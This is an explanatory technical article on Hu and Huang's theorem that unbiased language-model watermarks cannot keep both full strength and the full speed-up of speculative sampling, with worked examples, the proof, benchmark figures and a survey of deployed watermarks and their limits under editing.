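# Hu and Huang's no-go theorem: watermark strength versus speculative sampling speed in language models

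## What do watermarking and speculative sampling do, and why do they get in each other's way?

A large language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. Watermarking leaves a statistical trace in the text that readers cannot see but a detector with a secret key can test for. Speculative sampling speeds up generation by using a small model to propose tokens ahead of the large one. Hu and Huang (2024), in *Inevitable Trade-off between Watermark Strength and Speculative Sampling Efficiency for Language Models*, proved that within the broad family of methods they study, a model cannot keep both the exact watermark it would have without acceleration and the full speed-up it would have without a watermark. The only exceptions are vocabularies of one or two tokens, which no real language model has.

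The result matters more now than it did in 2024 because text watermarks have become a legal matter. Google already ran its SynthID watermark in all its Gemini text models, according to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson in *Anthropic’s LLM watermarking* (2026). In August 2026, Anthropic announced a version of the same scheme for future Claude models in *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026), and its help page, *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, now lists the models that carry it. OpenAI followed on October 5 with *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*. Its watermark covers ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex in the EU, and API customers can opt in, according to Southern's *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In* (2026).

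Anthropic and OpenAI both give the EU AI Act as their reason for watermarking. Article 50 requires providers to ensure that synthetic output, including text, is "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated", as quoted by the law professor Lilian Edwards in *Watermarks, Watermarks Everywhere, and not a Stop to Think?* (2026). The requirement has applied since August 2, 2026, with a transition period for older models. Anthropic calls its watermark's effect on speed "negligible" and does not mention speculative sampling.

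### Unbiased watermarks

At each step the model turns the text so far into a probability distribution P over its vocabulary, and a sampler draws the next token from P. *Watermarking in vLLM* (Rialland, Veitner and Ruiz, 2026), which describes the watermark in an open-source engine for running language models, gives the example of a step where "mat" has probability 57%, "chair" 25% and "table" 18%. Ordinary sampling picks the token using a fresh random number, then discards the number. A watermark instead uses a pseudorandom value, the watermark code E, computed from a secret key and the last few tokens (four by default in vLLM). The codes look random to anyone without the key, but anyone who has it can recompute them later because the preceding tokens are still in the text.

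What the code does to the choice depends on a reweighting function R, which takes P and E and returns a watermarked distribution R_E(P). The sampler draws the token from R_E(P) rather than from P. Hu and Huang restrict themselves to unbiased watermarks, those for which

𝔼[R_E(P)] = P for every P,

where the average 𝔼 runs over all codes E. A single code may shift the probabilities a long way, but the shifts cancel, and a reader without the key meets each token exactly as often as before. Other authors call such a watermark distortion-free. Not every watermark qualifies. An early and well-known design splits the vocabulary into "red" and "green" tokens and favours the green ones, which can distort the model's output.

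SynthID satisfies the condition with a tournament. *Improving the Trade-off Between Watermark Strength and Speculative Sampling Efficiency* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the version with two candidates. The code gives every token in the vocabulary a random bit, the sampler draws two tokens from P, and the token with the higher bit wins, with a coin toss to break ties. Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, A, B and C, with P = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), and the code gives B a 1 and the other two a 0. B wins whenever it is drawn, so its probability rises from 0.3 to 0.51, while A falls to 0.35 and C to 0.14. If every bit is flipped, B's probability instead falls by the same amount, to 0.09. SynthID runs many such rounds with fresh bits, and R_E(P) concentrates on a single token as the number of rounds grows.

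The scheme that Aaronson proposed at OpenAI in 2022, and on which SynthID builds, gets there in one step. Its code is a list of numbers U_i, one for each token i, each uniform between 0 and 1. The sampler emits the token with the largest value of

log(U_i) / P(i).

This is the Gumbel-max watermark, which Hu and Huang call DeltaGumbel. Once the code is fixed, R_E(P) puts probability 1 on one token. With U = (0.6, 0.9, 0.5) and the P above, the three values are −1.02, −0.35 and −3.47, so the watermark picks B, even though A has a higher probability under P.

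This rule is unbiased because, over all codes, it picks token i with probability P(i). The quantity −log(U_i) follows an exponential distribution with rate 1, the distribution of the waiting time for a random event that happens on average once per unit of time. Dividing by P(i) changes the rate to P(i). Picking the largest log(U_i)/P(i) means picking the smallest −log(U_i)/P(i), which is the shortest waiting time. Token i has the shortest time with probability P(i) divided by the sum of all the rates, and that sum is 1.

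If the same few tokens recur in a text, the code repeats too, and the choices are no longer independent. Hu and Huang's algorithms therefore record the contexts already used and sample without a watermark when one recurs, which makes the entire sequence unbiased, not just each token.

The detector needs only the text and the key, not the prompt or the model's probabilities. Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca*, a December 2026 description of the French company's own watermark, explains the principle with coins. If a secret seed generates a run of heads and tails, anyone who holds the seed can replay it, while a fair coin would match 12 given flips by luck with a probability of only about 0.00024. For the Gumbel-max watermark, the detector recomputes U for each token in the text and checks whether the values are suspiciously close to 1. A standard score adds up −log(1 − U) over the tokens. In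 ordinary text the tokens are independent of the codes, so U is uniform and the score grows by 1 per token on average. In watermarked text drawn from the example P, it grows by 1.78 per token on average.

A hundred such tokens would score about 178, while a hundred tokens of ordinary text would average 100, with a standard deviation of 10. The p-value is the probability that text without the watermark would score at least as high as the text being tested. Hu and Huang bound it with the Chernoff inequality, which limits the probability that a sum of random terms is far from its mean. For a score of 178, the bound is less than two in a billion.

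Real text raises the score less, because many of its tokens leave no choice. Anthropic's example is the title of Newton's *Principia*, after which "Mathematica" is the only right continuation. If P puts 0.99 on one token, that token wins under almost any code, and when it wins it adds less than 1.01 to the score on average, hardly more than an unwatermarked token would. The entropy of P measures how widely the probability is spread. It is 1.49 bits for the example P and 0.08 bits for a 99-to-1 split. He and colleagues prove that a token emitted by an unbiased watermark can carry no more information about the code than the entropy of P, and that the Gumbel-max watermark reaches this limit. Program code and mathematics therefore tend to hold a weaker mark than an essay of the same length.

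### Speculative sampling

Speculative sampling relies on hardware that lets a large model evaluate existing text faster than it can write new text. To write ten tokens in the ordinary way, the model has to run ten times in sequence, because each token depends on those before it. But it can compute its probabilities at ten positions of existing text in a single run. So the operator adds a much smaller draft model, with distribution Q, to supply that text. The large model, whose output is wanted, is called the target model and has distribution P. Each round works as follows.

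1. The draft model writes K tokens, one after another, each drawn from its own distribution Q at that position.
2. The target model computes P at all K positions, and at the one after them, in a single parallel run.
3. Starting from the first drafted token, the sampler keeps a token i with probability min(1, P(i)/Q(i)). If the target model likes the token at least as much as the draft model does, it always stays.
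4. At the first rejection the sampler discards the rest of the draft and emits a replacement token, drawn with probability proportional to (P(i) − Q(i))₊, the amount by which P exceeds Q, or zero where it does not. The round ends there.
5. If all K tokens survive, the sampler draws one bonus token from the target model's distribution at the next position, which step 2 has already supplied.

Every round yields at least one token, so the target model never runs more often than it would without the draft.

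The output follows P exactly, however bad the draft model is. A token i can be output at a given position in two ways. In the first, the draft model proposes i and the sampler keeps it, which happens with probability Q(i) × min(1, P(i)/Q(i)) = min(P(i), Q(i)). In the second, the sampler rejects a different token and draws i to replace it. The probability of a rejection is 1 − Σ min(P(i), Q(i)), which equals Σ (P(i) − Q(i))₊. After a rejection, i is drawn with probability (P(i) − Q(i))₊ divided by that same sum, so the second way has probability (P(i) − Q(i))₊. The two probabilities add up to P(i).

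The same calculation gives the speed, measured by the acceptance rate, which is the probability that a drafted token is kept. This rate is Σ min(P(i), Q(i)), the overlap of the two distributions. It equals 1 − TV(P, Q), where TV is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences |P(i) − Q(i)|. No rule that uses one draft per position and preserves P can accept drafted tokens more often, because the sampler cannot keep token i with probability greater than Q(i), the chance that the draft model proposes it, or P(i), the chance that it appears in the output.

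For the three-token vocabulary, let the draft model have Q = (0.3, 0.3, 0.4). It underrates A and overrates C.

| | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target model, P | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Draft model, Q | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Chance of keeping the token once drafted | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | |
| Drafted and kept | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Emitted as a replacement | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |

The sampler keeps every A and B and half of the Cs, so the acceptance rate is 0.8. It replaces the rejected Cs with As, which makes up exactly the probability A was missing.

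### A watermark on the target model alone

The obvious way to combine the two is to watermark the target model and leave the draft model unchanged. Speculative sampling works for any pair of distributions, so it still works with R_E(P) in place of P, and the text has exactly the watermark it should. But the speed now depends on the overlap between R_E(P) and Q, which can be very small.

With the Gumbel-max watermark, the code singles out one token and R_E(P) gives every other token probability zero. A drafted token survives only if it happens to be the one singled out. The code selects token i with probability P(i), the draft model proposes it with probability Q(i), and the two events are independent because the draft model does not use the code. The acceptance rate is therefore

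Σ P(i)Q(i) = 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.32,

down from 0.8. If these rates held at every position and the draft model wrote four tokens per round, each run of the target model would yield 1.47 tokens on average instead of 3.36. Most of the benefit is gone, while the operator still pays for the draft model.

A more accurate draft model would not solve this problem. Even if Q equaled P, the acceptance rate here would be only 0.38, while ordinary speculative sampling would accept every draft token. The loss comes from two models making the same uncertain choice with separate randomness. A weaker watermark reduces acceptance less. A single round of the SynthID tournament, averaged over all eight possible codes, lowers the rate only from 0.8 to 0.74, but it also leaves a much weaker signal for a detector to find.

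To recover the lost speed, Hu and Huang first let the draft model use the code too. The operator can do this because it runs both models and holds the key. Under the code U = (0.6, 0.9, 0.5), the target model's choice was B. The Gumbel-max rule applied to Q gives −1.70, −0.35 and −1.73, so the draft model also proposes B, and the sampler keeps it. If Q were equal to P, the two models would agree under every code and the acceptance rate would return to 1. A small and a large model always differ, so sharing the code recovers only part of the lost speed. By the theorem, no choice of reweighting functions recovers all of it for every P and Q while leaving the watermark intact.

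## What exactly does the theorem say, and why is it true?

Hu and Huang prove their result for the two-reweight framework, a family of methods that generalises the shared code described above. The operator chooses two reweighting functions in advance, R for the target model and R′ for the draft model, and feeds both the same watermark code E at each position. The draft model proposes a token i from R′_E(Q). A verification rule A then determines which token is emitted, where A(j|i) is the probability of emitting token j when the draft was i, so A(i|i) is the probability of keeping the draft. The rule may depend on P, Q and the code, so this definition covers the keep-or-replace test of ordinary speculative sampling and any other procedure that starts from a single drafted token.

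Under a fixed code, the emitted token has the distribution

R̂_E(P)(j) = Σ A(j|i) R′_E(Q)(i), summed over all drafts i.

Hu and Huang require this distribution to average to P over all codes, so that the text as a whole stays unbiased. They also require two other properties.

- Exact strength: R̂_E(P) = R_E(P). Under every code, the emitted token has the same distribution as if the operator had watermarked the target model and run it with no draft model at all.
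- Full acceptance: 𝔼[Σ A(i|i) R′_E(Q)(i)] = 1 − TV(P, Q). Averaged over codes, the sampler keeps drafted tokens as often as it would without a watermark.

Theorem 1 is that, for a vocabulary of more than two tokens, no combination of non-trivial reweighting functions R and R′ and a rule A has both properties for all P and Q.

"Non-trivial" excludes the function that ignores the code and returns P unchanged. Ordinary speculative sampling with that function has both properties but produces no watermark.

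The words "for all P and Q" matter because the operator fixes R and R′ before generation starts, and the same two functions have to serve at every position, whatever distributions the models produce there. By the theorem, no choice of R and R′ works for every pair, though a choice may work for some pairs, or even for most. He and colleagues make this explicit in their restatement, where a scheme with exact strength must fall short of full acceptance for at least one pair, and a scheme with full acceptance for every pair must lose exact strength for at least one.

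The right-hand side, R_E(P), does not involve Q. Exact strength therefore also requires that, once the code is fixed, changing the draft model leaves the distribution of the emitted token unchanged.

### A watermark that works for two tokens and fails for three

A simple watermark shows where the difficulty comes from. Its code is a single number U, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The watermark divides the line from 0 to 1 into one interval per token, each as long as that token's probability, and emits the token whose interval contains U. Token i is chosen with probability P(i), so the watermark is unbiased, and the code fully determines the token, as in the Gumbel-max watermark. *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) builds a practical scheme on this idea, with a random shuffle of the vocabulary as part of the code. For now, we omit the shuffle and keep the tokens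 in a fixed order.

Suppose the vocabulary has only two tokens, A and B, with P = (0.7, 0.3) and Q = (0.4, 0.6). The target model picks A when U is below 0.7, and the draft model picks A when U is below 0.4. They disagree only when U lies between 0.4 and 0.7, which has probability 0.3, equal to TV(P, Q). If the sampler always emits the target model's choice and counts the draft as accepted whenever the two choices match, it has exact strength and the full acceptance rate of 1 − TV(P, Q) = 0.7. The same holds for any other pair of distributions on two tokens, because there is only one boundary between the tokens, and its positions under P and Q differ by exactly the total variation distance.

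Now take the three-token pair from before, P = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and Q = (0.3, 0.3, 0.4).

| U between | Target model picks | Draft model picks | Draft kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0.3 | A | A | yes |
| 0.3 and 0.5 | A | B | no |
| 0.5 and 0.6 | B | B | yes |
| 0.6 and 0.8 | B | C | no |
| 0.8 and 1 | C | C | yes |

The models pick the same token with probability 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.6, whereas ordinary speculative sampling would accept with probability 0.8. All of the loss comes from B. Both models give B probability 0.3, so ordinary speculative sampling would never reject it. But A's interval is longer under P than under Q, so B's interval starts further to the right under P, and the two intervals for B overlap for only a third of their length.

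Putting B first on the line returns acceptance for this pair to 0.8, because B then occupies 0 to 0.3 under both distributions. But with the order B, A, C, acceptance falls to 0.6 for a pair that agrees on A and differs on the other two, such as P = (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) and Q = (0.3, 0.3, 0.4). A random shuffle of the order, which *A Statistical Framework of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2024) also includes in its definition of the watermark, spreads the loss across pairs. For the original pair, the two orders with B in the middle give 0.6 and the other four give 0.8, an average of about 0.73.

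None of this rules out a cleverer watermark. For that one needs the proof.

### The proof

Suppose some R, R′ and A do have both properties for all P and Q. The proof deduces, step by step, that R can only be the trivial function. (Where it speaks of every code, one may ignore exceptions that have probability zero.)

The proof starts with the case where the models agree, P = Q. Full acceptance then means an acceptance rate of 1, so the sampler must keep every drafted token under every code. The emitted token therefore has the draft's distribution, R′_E(P). By exact strength, its distribution is also R_E(P). So R′ = R, which means the draft model must use the same reweighting function as the target model. R′ is therefore unbiased, which Hu and Huang had not assumed.

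Next, let P and Q differ again. Under a fixed code, the drafted token has distribution R_E(Q) and the emitted token has distribution R_E(P). The ceiling on acceptance in ordinary speculative sampling applies to these two distributions as well, so the acceptance rate under that code is at most

Σ min(R_E(P)(i), R_E(Q)(i)) = 1 − TV(R_E(P), R_E(Q)).

Full acceptance therefore requires the watermarked distributions to be, on average, no further apart than P and Q themselves. They can never be closer on average. To see this, Hu and Huang use the dual form of total variation, in which TV(P, Q) is the largest amount by which P can exceed Q on any set of tokens. Let S be the set of tokens to which P gives more probability than Q, so that P(S) − Q(S) = TV(P, Q). Under each code, TV(R_E(P), R_E(Q)) is at least R_E(P)(S) − R_E(Q)(S), because S is only one of the sets available. Over all codes, this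 difference averages out to P(S) − Q(S), since R is unbiased. Hence

𝔼[TV(R_E(P), R_E(Q))] ≥ TV(P, Q).

In the interval example the left side is 0.4 and the right side is 0.2.

Full acceptance requires the two sides to be equal, which happens only if S is the best possible set under every code. So R_E(P)(i) − R_E(Q)(i) can never have the opposite sign to P(i) − Q(i), for any token i. If P gives a token more probability than Q, no code may reverse the order. If P and Q give a token equal probability, S does equally well with or without it, so the watermarked probabilities must also be equal under every code. The interval watermark violates this last condition because, when U is 0.7, it gives B probability 1 under P and 0 under Q, though P(B) = Q(B).

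So, once the code is fixed, a token's watermarked probability depends only on the probability the model gives that token. Let f_A(x) be the watermarked probability of A under this code when the model gives A probability x, and define f_B and f_C similarly. These functions never decrease as x grows. Each is 0 at x = 0, because if a token the model never produces could appear under some code, its average probability over the codes would be above 0.

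The watermarked probabilities still have to sum to 1. For the distribution (x, y, 1 − x − y),

f_A(x) + f_B(y) + f_C(1 − x − y) = 1.

Now move all of B's probability to A and leave C alone. The distribution becomes (x + y, 0, 1 − x − y), and

f_A(x + y) + f_C(1 − x − y) = 1.

Subtracting one equation from the other gives f_A(x) + f_B(y) = f_A(x + y). Setting x = 0 shows that f_B and f_A are the same function, and the same argument with the tokens in other roles covers f_C. Call the common function f. It satisfies

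f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y),

and f(1) = 1, because a token with all the probability leaves nothing for the others. Ten equal steps of 0.1 must add up to f(1), so f(0.1) = 0.1, f(0.2) = 0.2 and so on. The same reasoning works for every fraction, and since f never decreases, it cannot stray from the line in between. So f(x) = x for every x. In a larger vocabulary one can apply the argument to any three tokens and give the rest probability zero. Every code then returns P unchanged, and the watermark has vanished.

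The last step depends on the third token, because its probability stays fixed while probability moves between the other two. With only two tokens, the sum condition is f_A(x) + f_B(1 − x) = 1, so f_A can be any increasing function that runs from 0 to 1, and f_A determines f_B. In the interval watermark, f_A jumps from 0 to 1 where x passes U.

### A test for a particular scheme

The theorem guarantees that a bad pair exists without identifying it. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *TextSeal2*, a paper from Meta on a later watermark, give a shorter bound that one can apply to a particular scheme and a particular pair. Let p̃ and q̃ be the distributions of the emitted and the drafted token once the key is fixed. If these average out to P and Q over all keys, then

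acceptance rate ≤ 1 − 𝔼[TV(p̃, q̃)] ≤ 1 − TV(P, Q).

They take the left inequality from Hu and Huang's proof and prove the right one with Jensen's inequality, by which the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average. The convex function here is the positive part, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Total variation is the sum of the positive parts of p̃(i) − q̃(i), so taking the positive part before averaging makes each token's contribution at least as large as averaging first would.

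The right inequality is strict exactly when, for some token, p̃(i) − q̃(i) is positive under some keys and negative under others, each with positive probability. In the interval example, the difference for B is +1 when U lies between 0.6 and 0.8 and −1 when U lies between 0.3 and 0.5. The difference averages 0, but its positive part averages 0.2, which equals the lost acceptance probability.

The Gumbel-max watermark fails the same test on this pair, even when both models share the code. With U = (0.5, 0.7, 0.7), the target model picks B and the draft model picks C. With U = (0.7, 0.75, 0.5), the target model picks A and the draft model picks B. Small changes to either code don't change these choices, so both signs occur with positive probability and the sampler must lose some speed.

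This bound does not depend on reweighting functions, and it applies to any scheme with one draft per position. A watermark can therefore at best leave speed unchanged. The bound alone does not show that every exact watermark falls below 1 − TV(P, Q) somewhere, which still requires Hu and Huang's argument about f.

### How far the theorem reaches

A watermark can coexist with full acceptance if the operator gives up exact strength, as in Hu and Huang's own speed-keeping method. *Watermarkable Multi-Draft Speculative Sampling via Poisson Processes* (Liu, Wan and colleagues, 2026) therefore overstates the theorem in saying that "one cannot embed a watermark without degrading the performance of speculative sampling".

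This is easy to check with the interval code. If the draft model chooses its token by U, and the sampler applies the ordinary acceptance test to the original P and Q with a fresh random number, the acceptance rate is 0.8, as it was without a watermark, and the text follows P on average. The output still depends on U, and a detector can use that dependence. At U = 0.7, the draft token is C, and the sampler emits C half the time and A half the time. But a watermarked target model running alone would always have emitted B there, so the watermark differs from the one the operator started with, and it depends on Q.

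The theorem also does not quantify the loss in speed. No single figure could hold for all watermarks, because a weak enough watermark barely reduces speed. For example, a reweighting function that returns 99% of P mixed with 1% of the interval watermark is non-trivial, so the theorem applies to it, but on the example pair it lowers the acceptance rate only from 0.8 to 0.798. The speed lost with a useful watermark depends on the watermark and on the pairs (P, Q) that real models produce, and one has to measure it.

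Exact strength is the assumption most open to dispute. Hu and Huang defend it as sufficient to preserve detection. If the emitted token has the same distribution as before under every code, then any score a detector computes from the tokens and codes also has the same distribution, so detection is exactly as good as it was. But an operator normally uses only one score, and Hu and Huang acknowledge that the condition is necessary only to preserve every possible score.

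A sampler can violate exact strength without affecting detection by a single score. In the one-round SynthID tournament described earlier, the code that gives B a 1 and the other tokens a 0 turns P into (0.35, 0.51, 0.14). A detector that reads only the emitted token's bit finds a 1 with probability 0.51. Suppose the sampler instead moved 0.1 from A to C under this code, giving (0.25, 0.51, 0.24), and moved 0.1 from C to A under the code with all bits flipped. The text would stay unbiased and the detector's scores would have the same distribution, but the sampler would no longer maintain the watermark's strength by Hu and Huang's criterion. He et al. object on similar grounds that the criterion is binary, since a scheme that narrowly misses R_E(P) fails it just as a scheme with no watermark does. They propose a graded measure instead.

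Hu and Huang's proof covers only verification rules that take one drafted token per position, and they note that other frameworks may lead to different results. Liu and colleagues draw several tokens per position, but they do not present their scheme as a counterexample. They write in a footnote that the trade-off still applies for a fixed number of drafts, and that they improve on it by varying the number.

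## What does it cost to keep one property, and how does that compare with watermarking's other limits?

An operator who wants both a watermark and speculative sampling has to weaken one of them. Hu and Huang give a construction for each choice. In both, the draft model shares the watermark code and draws its token from R_E(Q), and any bonus token comes from R_E(P). The two constructions differ only in how the sampler checks the draft.

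- The strength-keeping method applies the ordinary test to the watermarked distributions. It keeps a drafted token i with probability min(1, R_E(P)(i)/R_E(Q)(i)) and draws a replacement in proportion to (R_E(P) − R_E(Q))₊.
- The speed-keeping method applies the same test to the original P and Q, as if there were no watermark.

The strength-keeping method works because speculative sampling reproduces its target distribution whatever the draft distribution is. With R_E(P) as the target, the emitted token follows R_E(P) under every code, so the watermark keeps its full strength. But the acceptance rate is then 1 − 𝔼[TV(R_E(P), R_E(Q))], which is at most 1 − TV(P, Q), as shown in the proof of the no-go theorem.

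In the speed-keeping method, the probability of accepting a drafted token does not depend on the code. Because R is unbiased, the draft model proposes token i with probability Q(i) when averaged over all codes. The average acceptance rate is therefore 1 − TV(P, Q) and the average output distribution is P, just as without a watermark. Under a single code, however, the output distribution can be far from R_E(P), as it was with the interval watermark.

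With the Gumbel-max watermark, the speed-keeping method's replacement tokens slightly weaken the evidence for the watermark. A replacement is never the token that the code favoured in the draft, so its U tends to be low. On the example pair, a kept draft token adds an average of 1.86 to the detector's score and a replacement adds 0.60, compared with 1 for a token of ordinary text.

Both methods must also record the context of a rejected draft, even though the reader never sees the drafted token. Suppose the speed-keeping method has just rejected C and emitted A. From that A, we can infer that the code favoured C. If the same context recurred with the same P and Q, and the sampler reused the code, the draft model would certainly propose C again. The second token would then be A or C with equal probability and never B, although B should appear 30% of the time. So the sampler records the context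 and draws without a watermark the next time. It doesn't need to record the contexts of drafts after the rejection, because it discards those drafts without checking them.

### How much speed can the strength-keeping method lose?

With the Gumbel-max watermark, the strength-keeping method accepts a draft exactly when both models pick the same token. In the waiting-time picture, token i has a clock E_i = −log(U_i), and the target model picks the token with the smallest E_i/P(i). Both models pick i if every other clock E_j exceeds E_i multiplied by the larger of P(j)/P(i) and Q(j)/Q(i). This happens with probability

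1 / Σ max(P(j)/P(i), Q(j)/Q(i)), summed over all tokens j.

For the example pair, this gives 0.3 for A, 0.25 for B and 0.2 for C, so the acceptance rate is 0.75. It was 0.8 without a watermark and 0.32 when the draft model did not share the code. The remaining loss of 0.05 comes entirely from B, which has the same probability under both models.

Daliri, Musco and Suresh study the same problem in *Coupling without Communication and Drafter-Invariant Speculative Decoding* (2024). Two parties hold distributions P and Q, share random numbers but exchange no messages, and try to draw the same token. With Gumbel sampling they succeed with probability at least

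(1 − TV(P, Q)) / (1 + TV(P, Q)),

which is 0.67 for the example. The formula above yields this floor quickly. Each term in its sum is at most max(P(j), Q(j)) / min(P(i), Q(i)), the maxima add up to 1 + TV, and the minima add up to 1 − TV.

The no-go theorem does not give the size of the loss, but the loss is bounded for the Gumbel-max watermark. The method that preserves watermark strength keeps at least 1/(1 + TV) of the ordinary acceptance rate, where TV is the total variation distance between the draft and target models. If TV is 0.1, the method loses at most about 9% of its acceptances. A draft model closer to the target therefore reduces the loss, which it could not do when the two models used separate randomness.

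### The 2024 measurements

Hu and Huang tested both methods on summaries of news articles from the CNN/DailyMail collection. The target model was Meta's Llama-7b, released in 2023, and the draft model had 68 million parameters, about a hundredth as many. The results below are for the Gumbel-max watermark. "Signal" is the negative logarithm of the p-value divided by the number of tokens, so a higher value means a detector needs less text.

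| Method | Drafted tokens per round | Tokens per run of the target model | Milliseconds per token | Signal per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither technique | 0 | 1 | 29.6 | 0 |
| Watermark only | 0 | 1 | 30.4 | 1.71 |
| Speculative sampling only | 1 | 1.551 | 21.6 | 0 |
| Speed-keeping | 1 | 1.549 | 22.6 | 0.640 |
| Strength-keeping | 1 | 1.511 | 23.2 | 1.71 |
| Speculative sampling only | 4 | 2.132 | 19.3 | 0 |
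| Speed-keeping | 4 | 2.125 | 20.8 | 0.280 |
| Strength-keeping | 4 | 1.987 | 22.2 | 1.71 |

With four drafts, keeping the watermark intact loses only 7% of the tokens per run, while keeping the full acceptance rate loses 84% of the watermark signal. When Hu and Huang used the larger Llama-13b or had the models write open-ended text, the losses were similar, at 5% to 8% of the tokens per run and about 85% of the signal.

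These signal figures come from a score that also uses the model's probabilities. A detector with only the text and the key gets less signal per token, averaging 0.375 when the method preserves watermark strength and 0.083 when it preserves speed. At those averages, reaching a p-value of one in a million takes about 37 tokens in the first case and 166 in the second. A long essay would be detectable either way, but a short answer might not be.

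The speed-keeping signal falls from 0.640 to 0.280 as the draft grows from one token to four. Hu and Huang do not explain the drop, but their token counts suggest a reason. With one draft token per round, more than half of the rounds end in a bonus token, which carries the target model's full watermark, and bonus tokens make up 35% of the text. With four, all the draft tokens are accepted in only about a tenth of the rounds, and bonus tokens fall to 5% of the text. Replacement tokens, which the sampler draws without the code, rise from 29% to 42%. The rest are accepted draft tokens, which carry the draft model's version of the watermark, and that version fits the target model's probabilities less well.

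Strength-keeping slows generation more than the token counts suggest. With four draft tokens, it takes 15% longer per token than unwatermarked speculative sampling, compared with the 7% implied by the token counts. Speed-keeping also takes 8% longer, although it accepts as many draft tokens as unwatermarked sampling, so about half of strength-keeping's delay comes from computing the watermark. The theorem doesn't apply to that part, and better software could reduce it. Watermarking can also change the best draft length. Strength-keeping was fastest with two draft tokens, at 21.5 milliseconds per token, and unwatermarked speculative sampling with three, at 19.0. Even so, strength-keeping was 29% faster than watermarking without a draft model.

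Hu and Huang note that a user who measures response times could infer from the slowdown that a service uses the method that preserves watermark strength, even though the text doesn't reveal this without the key. This matters only to an operator who wants to hide the watermark's existence, and the companies that now watermark under the EU AI Act announce that they do.

The experiment is two years old, and Hu and Huang say that their small models and basic draft model do not give the best speed-ups available.

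### SynthID's two recipes

Google's engineers had encountered the same trade-off in practice. Their SynthID-Text paper, *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues), appeared in *Nature* in October 2024, the same month Hu and Huang posted their paper. It describes two ways to combine the tournament watermark with speculative sampling. The "high-detectability" method preserves the watermark's detectability but may slow generation. The "fast" method preserves the speed of speculative sampling, provided the watermark is unbiased for each token, but can make the watermark harder to detect.

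For the fast recipe, Dathathri and colleagues also propose a detector that learns from examples how to weigh the evidence in each token. This recovers some detectability without changing generation, so the signal an operator loses depends partly on the detector. They prove no impossibility result. Hu and Huang showed that the need to choose between the two recipes was not just an engineering limitation.

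### Limits that remain without a draft model

An operator could avoid the no-go theorem altogether by giving up speculative sampling. Several other limits would remain.

One is the entropy ceiling that He and colleagues proved. With an unbiased watermark, the information that a token carries about the code equals

entropy of P − average entropy of R_E(P).

He and colleagues define the watermark's strength as this quantity and prove that it determines how fast the p-value shrinks under the best possible test, which knows the model's probabilities. The number of tokens a detector needs to reach a p-value of α is about log(1/α) divided by the average strength. For a p-value of 1%, that is 5 tokens if every step matches the example P, but 82 if one token always has probability 0.99. The formula holds for long texts, so the 5-token figure is only a rough guide.

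Hu and Huang's plain watermark came close to this ceiling. Its signal was 1.71, and its text had a log perplexity of 1.77 per token, which estimates the entropy when a model scores its own output. A better watermark could have added little. The ceiling applies even if nobody edits the text and speed doesn't matter.

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, in *Can AI-Generated Text Be Reliably Detected?* (2023), bound detection by the distance between machine text and human text. They measure a detector by its AUROC, the probability that it gives a random machine text a higher score than a random human text, and prove that

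AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2,

where TV is now the total variation distance between the two kinds of text. At a distance of 0.2, no detector can exceed 0.68, when guessing would achieve 0.5. Taken literally, the bound does not limit an intact watermark, because a detector with the key looks at the text and the codes together. An unbiased watermark would be detectable even if the model wrote exactly like a person. The bound becomes relevant when someone without the key has rewritten the text and the link to the codes is weak. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) answers that the distance grows with the amount of text, so that a long enough sample remains detectable unless the two distributions are identical.

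*Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) proves that no watermark is strong if an attacker can judge the quality of a text and can make small random changes that often preserve it. A strong watermark here is one that nobody with limited computing power can erase without seriously damaging the quality of the text. The attacker needs neither the key nor any knowledge of the scheme. The result depends most on the second assumption, which also requires that the changes can reach a wide range of good texts, not just close variants of the original. That is plausible for an essay but much less so for a short factual answer, which has few good alternatives. The theorem also concerns deliberate removal, which most readers and writers don't attempt.

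Other desirable features of a watermark also have drawbacks, as Pang, Hu and colleagues show in *No Free Lunch in LLM Watermarking* (2024). A watermark that survives small edits also survives an edit that reverses the meaning of a sentence, so a provider's watermark may appear on a statement its model never wrote. Using several keys makes the watermark harder to imitate but can make it easier to remove. A public detector helps dishonest users as well as honest ones. These findings are supported by experiments, but they concern particular kinds of design and are less general than the theorems above. OpenAI keeps its detector off the public web for a different reason, which it describes as "the risk of missed watermarks and false positives" (quoted in Rijo, *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, 2026).

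### What editing does to a deployed watermark

OpenAI's watermark, textGrain, deliberately gives up some strength to keep some variety in the text. Under the Gumbel-max watermark, the same prompt and key always produce the same text. Xiang Li, first author of the textGrain report and a co-author of He and colleagues' paper, explained the idea to 樊 (2026) in *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号*. Suppose the model finds "warm" and "cold" equally likely. Half of the keys raise "warm" to 70% and the other half lower it to 30%, so the average stays at 50%. By He and colleagues' formula, this kind of watermark carries 12% of the information that the entropy would allow. In textGrain, the operator sets an explicit limit on how much of the entropy the watermark may use. Mistral offers an option with a similar purpose, which mixes private randomness into each token choice.

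Detection works well on unedited text. Rijo reports that OpenAI's detector, with a target of 1% false positives, found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and about 95% of 400-token passages. The rates were "substantially lower" for mathematics.

Light editing undoes much of this. In 400-token texts, detection fell from 92% to 66% when synonyms replaced 10% of the words, and to 17% when they replaced 25%, according to 樊. Detection falls by more than the share of changed words because each code depends on the preceding tokens. In a watermark that uses four of them, as vLLM's does by default, a token keeps its link to the code only if it and the four before it are unchanged. If edits change one token in ten at random, 59% of the tokens keep that link, and if they change one in four, only 24% do. When the signal is weak, the evidence in a summed score also falls roughly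 in proportion to the square of that share.

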